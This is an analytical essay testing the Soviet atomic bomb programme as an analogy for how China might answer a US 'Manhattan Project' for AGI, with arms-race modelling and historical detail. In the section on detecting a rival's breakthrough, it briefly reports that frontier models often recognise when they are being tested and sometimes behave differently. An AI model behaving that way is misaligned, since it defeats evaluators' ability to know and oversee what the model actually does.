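# Where the Soviet atomic precedent fails as an analogy for AGI races

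## The Soviet crash programme and the argument built on it

The Soviet atomic bomb project was the first national effort to match the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. It began in 1942 as small-scale laboratory research. In August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin turned it into a crash programme, a state effort that gives one technical goal first claim on money, people and materials. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

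This history has returned to policy debate because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. Some advisers to the American government want a government-led, centrally funded national AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Critics reply that the Manhattan Project provoked a rival within four years and that a national AGI project would do the same, this time in China. The strength of that prediction depends on how closely what would drive a Chinese response matches what drove the Soviet one.

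### From one laboratory to an industry

Nuclear research in the Soviet Union all but stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. It resumed on 28 September 1942, when Stalin signed the State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942). The decree gave the Academy of Sciences until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It made modest demands for this feasibility study, requiring the Academy to organise one special laboratory and a lifting-machinery factory in Kazan to build an experimental centrifuge.

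In February 1943 the committee put Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, in charge. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) celebrates the institute that grew out of his laboratory, but it draws on the institute's archive and shows how little he started with: one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. In January 1944 the laboratory employed 100 people, including support staff. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, pleading for more backing, and that December Beria took over supervision of the project.

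The Soviet programme was still small in the spring of 1945. David Holloway, who wrote the first comprehensive history of the programme, estimates in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, were working on it early that year. In May, after Germany's defeat, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for an expansion that would add 400 people to the laboratory.

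Three months later the programme was far more ambitious. On 20 August the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee of nine men under Beria, two of them physicists, with authority over everything from prospecting for ore to producing the bomb. A new First Main Directorate would run the laboratories and plants, with first claim on the planned economy's resources. The Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and Gosplan, the state planning agency, had to write those amounts into the plan. The directorate's institutes and factories did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. Nobody outside could interfere in its work, or ask for information about it, without special permission. The committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes and factories the directorate should absorb.

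Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to build on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense, though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Kurchatov's team achieved a controlled chain reaction on 25 December 1946, in an experimental reactor with about 450 tons of graphite and nearly 50 tons of uranium. The first industrial plutonium reactor reached its design capacity in June 1948. A plant for separating the plutonium opened that December and another for shaping it into metal in February 1949, and by mid-1949 the programme had enough plutonium for one bomb. The test in August was still behind the programme's own schedule. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet that date.

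Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives a 1950 CIA estimate of up to 460,000 people working on the programme. Official Soviet figures for 1951, which Holloway cites in the interview, come to more than 600,000. About 200,000 of these were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining at home. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and production plants. Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that many of the builders were prisoners. Both totals postdate the first test, so they include some people who were working on later bombs. Even so, the programme grew by a factor of several hundred in about six years, and the growth began in August 1945.

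### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-known proposal for an American equivalent comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains 32 recommendations. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole.

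The commissioners defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a very high bar, closer to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also recommended that the secretary of defense give items needed for AI development a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. The rating is a market economy's version of the 1945 clause that bound Gosplan, since both give one project first claim on materials.

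The proposed AGI project resembles the Manhattan Project less than its name suggests. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. Private funding pledges also exceeded the Manhattan Project's cost within months of the commission's report. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) puts that cost at around $30 billion, adjusted for inflation. In January 2025, backers of Stargate, a privately funded venture to build data centres, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. A national AGI project would therefore add to an American effort that any rival can already see.

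### The objection, premise by premise

The critics' argument has three steps. First, a rival government learns of the project and sees it as a threat. Second, the rival starts a project it would not otherwise have started, or expands an existing one more than it would have. Third, because the two states are racing, each accepts risks it would have refused if working alone. If all three steps hold, the project leaves the country that began it less safe than before. The critics cite the Soviet Union as evidence for the second step, usually called action and reaction, in which one state's build-up causes a rival to build up.

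*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the most developed version of the argument, applied to superintelligence. It adopts the assumptions of people who want to race and works out what else follows from them, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or would be militarily decisive. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including the power to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

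A Chinese government that believed both assumptions would see an American project as a danger to its existence. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape the consequences, and reject each. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and hiring would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

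The critics expect China to respond somewhat differently from the Soviet Union. They emphasise sabotage, cyberattack or a limited military strike before the project is complete, and theft of the trained model, more than a parallel crash programme. Theft and attack form a dilemma, because if spies can get in, the rival keeps pace easily, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack. Yet Stalin, facing an actual American monopoly on the bomb, did not attack. He stole what he could and built his own. On the middle premise, then, the critics' case relies more on the history than on the theory, which is why the short version in AI Frontiers, written for a wider public, opens with the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the arms race that followed.

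Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes each side more reckless because competition draws people and money away from research on control and towards raw capability. They think the same assumption of a decisive advantage makes this worse, because a lead can only be decisive if capabilities rise very fast, which leaves little time to work out how to keep a system under control. They also warn that whoever controlled such a system would hold overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, a danger that has no counterpart in the Soviet case.

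They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p exceeds one in nine. This is why they think inspection of a treaty could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

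The whole result depends on setting the value of winning alone at 2. If that value is 9, the government needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival. If it is 12, no degree of confidence is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour a national project mostly believe that the United States could win and keep control of what it had built, so they would choose a high number. No game matrix can settle this disagreement about the value of winning.

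The paper also differs from the proposal it criticises in that it addresses superintelligence rather than AGI. Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence because it is the clearest case for a decisive advantage. They are more cautious about AGI, since a state might gain from spreading it through the economy without having been first to build it, and rivals might stay roughly level. If AGI is like that, a foreign AGI project is much less frightening, which weakens both the first premise and the case for racing. The commissioners' very demanding definition of AGI brings it closer to superintelligence, but some difference remains.

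### How much of a rival's effort is a reaction

Advocates of a national project answer the argument from provocation by saying that China will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman report the view that a race is inevitable and show how it can make racing rational. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it regards as equally bad, so it decides to build. The 20 per cent is a belief about what China would do if the United States did not provoke it.

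So the quantity in dispute is the marginal response: the rival effort that a national project would cause beyond what would have happened without it. An equation from the study of arms races helps to pin it down. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, worked on the mathematics of war between the two world wars, and one side of his model is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the rival's effort and y is one's own. The coefficient k measures how strongly the rival reacts to what it sees. The coefficient a stands for restraint, since the more a state already spends, the harder cost and fatigue pull it back. The last term, g, collects the motives the rival would have even if nobody opposed it, such as profit, prestige or fear of some third country. Effort grows while the right-hand side is positive and comes to rest when it reaches zero, at

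x = (ky + g)/a

This example sets a = 1 and compares two imaginary rivals, one driven mostly by its own motives and the other mostly by reaction. One's own effort then doubles from 10 to 20.

| Rival | k | g | x when y = 10 | x when y = 20 | Marginal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly own motives | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Mostly reaction | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

Before the change, both rivals are putting in an effort of 10, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by counting laboratories or budgets. When y increases, each rival's effort rises by k/a times the increase, whatever the value of g. An advocate may point to the size of China's AI industry as proof that China is racing anyway, and a critic may point to 600,000 Soviet workers as proof of provocation. Both are drawing conclusions, about g and k respectively, from a measurement of x.

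The difference between the two rivals widens if the home country also reacts, which Richardson's full model represents with a second equation. Suppose both sides have the same k, a stays at 1, and the home country adds 10 units of effort for reasons of its own. With k = 0.2, the rival ends up about 2 units higher, much as before. With k = 0.8, it ends up about 22 units higher, because each side keeps responding to the other's increases. If the product of the two reaction coefficients exceeds the product of the two restraints, the race never settles and effort on both sides keeps growing.

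The equation is crude. Nobody has a unit for measuring "effort" towards AGI, and real governments do not react linearly. The equation leaves out pre-emptive strikes and includes theft only as something that makes a given effort go further. It is useful for showing which observations would count as evidence about k. One would need to see x change after y has changed, while the rival's other motives stay roughly constant, or read the rival's own records of why it acted.

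Historians have some of both for the Soviet Union. The request of May 1945 and the edict of August came from the same leadership, advised by the same physicists, about three months apart. The return of peace freed people and factories, but it can explain only a small part of the jump. The war with Germany, which had consumed most of what the country had, was already over when Kurchatov and Beria asked for their 400 people. In Holloway's judgement, which Carnegie Quarterly quotes, Stalin saw the American monopoly as a greater danger than the bomb itself, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious remedy. The jump and Stalin's motives both suggest a high k.

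But g was not zero. Stalin had authorised uranium research in 1942, and the project was growing slowly before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years and invested heavily after 1945 in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as in the bomb. The United States had no monopoly on those other technologies. A leader with that outlook would very probably have wanted atomic weapons eventually, whatever the Americans did, though perhaps not by 1949 and perhaps not at the expense of everything else.

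Holloway thinks that Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if President Truman had told him about the American one before using it. He may well be right, and if so, candour would not have removed the provocation. But this is not evidence of what Stalin would have done without an American bomb, although it is often used that way, because the American bomb still exists in Holloway's scenario.

The Soviet case also shows that the coefficient k can change. Soviet intelligence knew in the autumn of 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and it later reported on the American project in some detail, but Moscow did rather little in response for nearly four years. The most important thing to understand about the precedent is how Hiroshima changed Moscow's response, and a fixed k cannot represent that change.

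### Which differences matter

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past, found by searching academic databases, preprints and policy reports in English. The works justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies can transform societies, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could cause harm on a large scale. They also repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private firms lead its development, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon and has uses throughout the economy.

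Hatz's main finding is that several uses of the comparison hold despite these differences, because they do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Writers can use nuclear strategy's vocabulary of deterrence and stability to describe exactly how AI departs from the nuclear pattern. Nuclear history provides warnings about what fails, such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In such warnings, Hatz points out, a difference can itself be the lesson, as when it shows that a policy that worked for reactors will not work for software. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered proposals just as bold.

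This is a fair defence of the literature, with two reservations. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which will have excluded some of the people who think the whole comparison is a mistake. More importantly, Hatz's list of uses does not include the argument from provocation, that China would respond to a national AGI project with a crash programme because the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project with one. This is a forecast drawn from a single case. Two works in the review raise the general problem. Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that there is only one nuclear age to learn from. A forecast of this kind does need the two cases to be similar, but only in whatever produced the Soviet response.

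Five factors produced the Soviet crash programme. The trigger was Hiroshima, which persuaded Stalin to give the project priority over almost everything else. The actor was a state that owned every factory and institute it needed and could reassign them by decree. The knowledge came from a strong school of Soviet physics, with help from spies. The scarce input was uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough. The technical threshold was a successful explosion, which meant the American monopoly ended on a definite date.

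A difference between AI and the bomb bears on the argument only if it changes one of these, and many familiar differences do not. For example, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. That is a serious problem for anyone verifying a treaty, but it has little to do with whether a rival government starts a crash programme.

The differences that matter could weaken or strengthen the critics' case. If nothing in AI shocks a government as Hiroshima shocked Stalin, k may stay low, and their case is weaker than the history suggests. If Chinese companies would build AGI for profit regardless, g is large, and a US national project is responsible for less of what China does. If a country can deny its rival the chips, the rival's costs rise. In the table's reactive case, doubling a from 1 to 2 cuts the marginal response from 8 to 4. But if ideas and trained models cross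 borders more easily than bomb designs did, a rival can respond more cheaply and quickly than the Soviet Union did, and the critics have understated their case.

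## Hiroshima as the trigger, and why AI may have no equivalent

By the summer of 1945 Soviet leaders had most of the facts about the American bomb. In October 1941 Moscow received a report, written about three months earlier, in which British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, later described the plutonium bomb in detail. Several agents then told Beria that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July 1945 and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin apparently saw this last report just before leaving for the Potsdam conference, though the evidence is uncertain.

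None of this produced a crash programme, partly because Beria distrusted his own sources. A KGB officer recalled, in a letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, that Beria thought the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future". The worry was reasonable, because even if every stolen document was genuine, the Americans might have been wrong about whether the bomb would explode.

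Hiroshima removed that doubt by showing that the bomb worked, and it was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected. Pruitt (2018), in *The Hiroshima Bombing Didn't Just End WWII*, gives its force as about 15 kilotons, three times the yield that the agents had predicted for the July test of a different design. The bombing also showed that the United States would use such a weapon on a city. It is unclear whether Moscow had any warning. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported the plan to use the bomb against Japan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew. In his chapter *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway writes that Stalin saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive it of gains in the Far East and give Washington the upper hand in the postwar settlement.

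### What Stalin did after Potsdam

Truman had told Stalin about the bomb on 24 July, thirteen days before Hiroshima, at the end of a session at Potsdam. Nobody has found an official record, but the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* sets out the American and British recollections, which differ slightly. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and that Stalin was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, remembered Truman saying he had also told Stalin that the United States would use the weapon very soon unless Japan surrendered. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. Stalin's interpreter maintained that Stalin only nodded.

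Truman concluded that Stalin had not understood the message, writing on the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library, "He didn't realize what I was talking about!" Truman was almost certainly wrong, since Stalin had signed memoranda expanding the Soviet atomic project.

Historians are less sure what Stalin did next. Three Soviet memoirists who were at Potsdam wrote that he said the Soviet Union would have to speed up its own work. The historian Gregg Herken told Pruitt that Stalin went straight to his subordinates and demanded faster progress from Kurchatov. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books had heard a similar story from a Russian historian who was at Potsdam as a junior official, but gave it little weight because that historian's book contained serious errors. If these accounts are right, a private remark was enough to speed up the Soviet effort.

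Stalin's military orders are better evidence than memoirs because they were not shaped by hindsight. He had planned to attack Japanese forces on 10 August, and he did not change the date after his talk with Truman. After Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by 48 hours, fearing that Japan would surrender before the Soviet Union could claim the territory its allies had promised. The edict creating the Special Committee came exactly two weeks after Hiroshima. Potsdam may have led to an instruction to hurry, but the Soviet Union reallocated men and materials only after the bombing.

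The historian Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that the bombing shocked Stalin less than most people suppose. Radchenko takes Stalin's decision to put Beria in charge of the atomic project in December 1944 as proof that Stalin already meant to keep the Americans from getting too far ahead. The Soviet ambassador to Japan played down the damage in a report of September 1945, noting that the streetcar tracks had survived. Two months later Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. Radchenko thinks Stalin wanted the bomb mainly as a mark of great-power status.

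Yet Radchenko also writes that Stalin redoubled his efforts after Hiroshima, so he and Holloway disagree more about how frightened Stalin was than about whether the programme accelerated. Stalin's remark to Gomułka is weak evidence either way, because a leader who had resolved not to look intimidated would have said the same thing even if terrified. It is more telling that Stalin ordered an all-out programme without expecting an early war. Moscow knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. Stalin therefore seems to have been responding to a change in the Soviet Union's standing at least as much as to physical danger.

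If the sight of a destroyed city moved Stalin, a government will not react to AI in the same way until someone uses AI to do something comparably violent. But if he was moved by a loss of standing, a rival's public and undeniable lead in AI might be enough.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

The best-known candidate for an AI shock involved prestige rather than violence. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

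Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victories a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Quartz reported more cautiously that, according to the professors, the victories had played a role. The phrase is now common, but Axios, Quartz and Ding all took the professors' testimony from the same New York Times article, and the testimony of two advisers is thin evidence of what moved a government.

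The dates of earlier plans are a better test of whether AlphaGo's defeat of Lee triggered China's AI push. Officials had begun work on at least two such plans before that match. AI was already the eleventh item in the State Council's "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan. CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that they wrote it to carry out the 2015 policy and devoted it largely to smart homes, self-driving cars, wearable devices and robots.

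The government did give AI a higher priority, though. In July 2016 it announced fifteen "megaprojects", a designation that brings substantial funding, and AI was not one of them. It added AI as the sixteenth in February 2017, eleven months after Lee lost and three months before Ke did. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, and it fits the professors' account, but it would also fit if Chinese officials had noticed the same advances in machine learning that investors everywhere were noticing. Most likely AlphaGo led the government to do sooner, and on a larger scale, something it was going to do anyway.

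The 2017 plan also did not give AI first claim on any resources. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers calls it "not a moonshot" and compares it to a list for Santa, with some passages included only to placate rival departments. In the same collection, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster trace the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted a role. Ding concludes that economic benefit was the main and immediate motive. In Richardson's equation, China's reaction to AlphaGo corresponds to a small positive k (the response to a rival) added to a large g (motives that don't depend on the rival).

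### From ChatGPT to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the following year governments responded mainly with rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft regulations for generative AI in April 2023 and brought a milder version into force that August. It was already regulating AI-generated content, and had completed its rules on synthetic media five days before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. ChatGPT influenced this order more than it did the Chinese rules, since few people in Washington had been considering such an order a year earlier. But the United States took its most aggressive step against Chinese AI, restricting exports of advanced chips, in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

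On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek sent a signal in the other direction by releasing R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The release startled American investors and officials, but some of the American moves that followed had other origins. Stargate's backers announced it the day after R1 came out, but they had clearly been planning it for much longer. President Trump ordered an AI action plan on 23 January, before the stock market fell in response to R1, as part of a promised reversal of Biden's policy. His administration published the plan in July under the title *Winning the Race*.

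By December 2025 the same administration was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Whatever the commercial reasons for the sales, they suggest that DeepSeek did not affect Washington the way Hiroshima affected Moscow.

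AI companies now rely heavily on the strongest models of 2026 to build the next ones, which gives governments more to react to. Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stage of an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves AI. When calls for a slowdown reached Washington in September 2026, Trump played them down, declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was already ahead of China and everyone else. His position was much the same as in the 2025 action plan. The New York Times wrote in a headline that month that Washington "stirs, but mostly slumbers". It is too early to judge a full year's response in either Washington or Beijing.

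More recently still, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. In one respect this is the closest parallel to Hiroshima so far, because nobody can reasonably doubt that the proof is correct, whereas Beria could suspect a spy's report of being a trap and an official can suspect a company of exaggerating its test scores. But the proof demonstrates mathematical ability, and a defence ministry would still have to work out what that ability implies for weapons, codes or the economy. By early December about as much time had passed as between Hiroshima and Stalin's edict. Any measure a government announces so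 soon is as likely to have been planned before the proof as to be a response to it.

None of these events showed one state using AI against another in a way that threatened a third. When the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin reacted most strongly to the implied threat to the Soviet Union.

### Fallout on a filter

The bombing of Hiroshima was public, so other states did not have to detect it. A state trying to build superintelligence quietly would pose a problem closer to the one the United States faced in 1949, when it had to detect the first Soviet atomic test. Burr (2009) explains in his introduction to the declassified American records that the Soviet leadership wanted to keep the test secret so as not to give Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

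The Soviet attempt to keep the test secret failed because the Americans were sampling the air. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had assigned the air force to detect foreign atomic activity, and by the spring of 1949 weather planes routinely carried filters between Japan and Alaska. On 3 September, five days after the Soviet test, one plane returned with filters that gave 85 and 153 counts per minute on a Geiger counter. The air force's alert level was 50, lowered from 100 a month before. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) describes the 92 extra flights that followed, the more than 500 radioactive samples, and the discovery of barium, cerium and molybdenum in amounts that no natural event could explain. On 9 September the CIA director's report to Truman, later highlighted by Foreign Policy, described only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. Truman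 announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

Even this detection came only after 111 earlier alerts, all of which had natural causes. A false alarm didn't rule out a Soviet test either, because the planes might have missed one. The filters were useful because the Americans knew what to look for. They had practised on their own explosions in the Pacific in 1948, when they knew the time and place of each blast.

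An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that the first superintelligence is unlikely to have an equivalent of those filters. Each side's intelligence service may be unable to tell when a rival has crossed the threshold, or when its systems have really begun to improve themselves. Even the builders may take time to recognise what they have, the article adds, whereas Kurchatov knew as soon as his bomb was tested in August 1949 that it worked.

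The argument is sound for a system its owners keep to themselves. Nobody has a confirmed superintelligence to study, so nobody knows what traces one would leave. Rendall and colleagues point out that current frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently, so testing the system directly would help less than one might hope. Outsiders can still see data centres, chip purchases and power lines, but these are evidence of effort and reveal little about results. American intelligence had such evidence in the 1940s too. CIA officers obtained details of East German production of calcium for refining uranium, but the agency's analysts ignored this information. Three days before Truman's announcement, those analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

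A government may have trouble detecting an intelligence explosion even inside its own borders. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines whether the American government could do so and recommends that it halt development, secure the trained model and convene experts if it sees the warning signs. According to the paper, the government would then probably nationalise AI development and seek an arrangement with other major powers. A foreign government could hardly miss steps like these, so its first clear sign of an American breakthrough might be the emergency response.

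### Late, or again and again

This suggests that without a single shock, governments will respond late. Both sides did so in the 1940s. Moscow waited for Hiroshima, and Washington held to a forecast that was already wrong. Some senior American officials doubted the Soviet bomb even after filters had caught its fallout. Rendall and colleagues expect a similar delay with superintelligence, because policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They note one benefit of this complacency, which is that a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it.

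The other inference is that governments will respond repeatedly to signs that might mean nothing. Rendall and colleagues also give grounds for this, since AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and two governments looking at the same evidence may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. In 1949 a false alarm led to a few more flights and some laboratory work, after which chemists could say that the dust had not come from a bomb. A government alarmed by a rival's AI has no comparable test, so it may act on the alarm and never learn whether it was false.

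The events since 2016 look more like the second pattern. Governments reacted to several of them, usually within a year, with plans, regulations and priorities that in most cases built on work already under way. They have also backtracked on some of these measures, as the United States did on chip controls. But one pattern can follow the other. Soviet leaders expanded their project gradually, on uncertain evidence, before one event made it a national priority. A decade of modest reactions to AI therefore does not indicate whether a shock is still to come.

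### When the announcement comes first

Critics of a national AGI project can reply that the announcement alone would alert Beijing, years before there was any product to detect, because Congress would debate and fund the project in public. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Stalin's full response came only once the bomb existed. There is some evidence that Beijing would pay attention. Ding found that Chinese officials followed other countries' AI strategies closely and used the American one in particular as a reference point. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, which does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, may feel compelled to start if talk of a race takes hold.

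A rival would learn something about American intentions from an announcement, but not whether AGI can be built or what it could do. Beria held back because he had the same doubts about the atomic bomb. Truman's remark at Potsdam was a kind of announcement, and it had far less visible effect than Hiroshima. The comparison is imperfect, because Truman was deliberately vague and Stalin had only thirteen days to act on the remark before Hiroshima. When asked what would have happened if Truman had spoken more openly, Holloway thought Stalin would probably have taken it as a threat, but he was not sure.

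The US response to China's 2017 AI plan offers a rough test of the reverse case. The plan publicly declared a national ambition to lead the world in AI. Congress responded in August 2018 by creating a commission to study AI and national security, and in February 2019 Trump signed an order that promoted AI research but provided no new money. The United States did not begin a crash programme. However, the Chinese plan was a list of aspirations. A programme with tens of billions of dollars and a DX rating would be harder to dismiss, because a rival could see the money being spent and the orders being placed.

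Publicity would also let a rival respond sooner. Secrecy, the German invasion and Beria's suspicions delayed the Soviet crash programme until the United States had finished its bomb, and the American monopoly then lasted four years. If China took a public AGI project seriously, it could begin responding the day Congress funded the project. Even a response much weaker than Stalin's might then leave the United States with a shorter lead than it had over the Soviet Union.

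## State programmes in 1945 and private companies in AI

When the US Army took charge of developing the atomic bomb in 1942, there was no atomic industry, so the Army paid companies to create one. General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, approved the sites, and the government owned the plants that contractors designed, built and operated. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. DuPont asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents, largely because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Other firms ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. The contractors did not choose what to make and could not have sold it to anyone else.

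The Soviet Union had no contractors to hire, so Stalin reassigned people who already worked for him. In August 1945 the State Defense Committee released Boris Vannikov from his post as people's commissar of munitions to run the First Main Directorate. The head of Gosplan, which allocated the country's materials, sat on the Special Committee and helped decide how much the bomb needed. A Technical Council of eleven, eight of them scientists, examined research plans and plant designs before the Special Committee ruled on them. Vannikov's first deputy, Avraami Zavenyagin, came from the secret police, whose labour camps supplied many of the builders.

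DuPont could decline the work, and it left Hanford in 1946. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists on the Special Committee, quarrelled with Beria and resigned within months. The next year he lost the institute he had founded. But in both countries the government set the goal and was the only customer for the result. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, stress that the American experts all worked towards a single goal that the military enforced. They doubt that a modern government could gather AI researchers in the same way, since many people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would be horrified to see them shut away in a secret laboratory.

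### What the companies spend

A frontier AI company raises money from investors, decides for itself what to build and sells the result to the public. Its budget can now exceed that of the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 prices and $38 billion in 2025 prices. Martin and Halina, writing in 2019, thought that only a wealthy state could fund a technical project that expensive, and probably only in wartime. They had good reason, since Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion.

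Tim Wu wrote in the Financial Times that major American technology companies had spent more than $350 billion on AI-related infrastructure in a year and were projected to spend over $400 billion in 2026. The first figure is about nine times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy. The Manhattan Project's total cost equalled a little under 1 per cent of American output in 1945, while the companies spent a little over 1 per cent of output in a single year.

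Companies are spending much of this money in the hope of winning customers they don't yet have, whereas Groves never had to earn back what he spent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that the company expected to end that year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. It had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Its revenue has grown a good deal since then, but it would have to grow several times over to cover commitments on that scale.

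### Tooze on money, Gibbons on authority

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, thinks the comparison fails because of how AI is funded. The day before, on 2 October, he had argued in the Financial Times that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project in its "political economy". The wartime project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. The main actors are therefore businessmen with large conflicts of interest. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, people at once suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own position.

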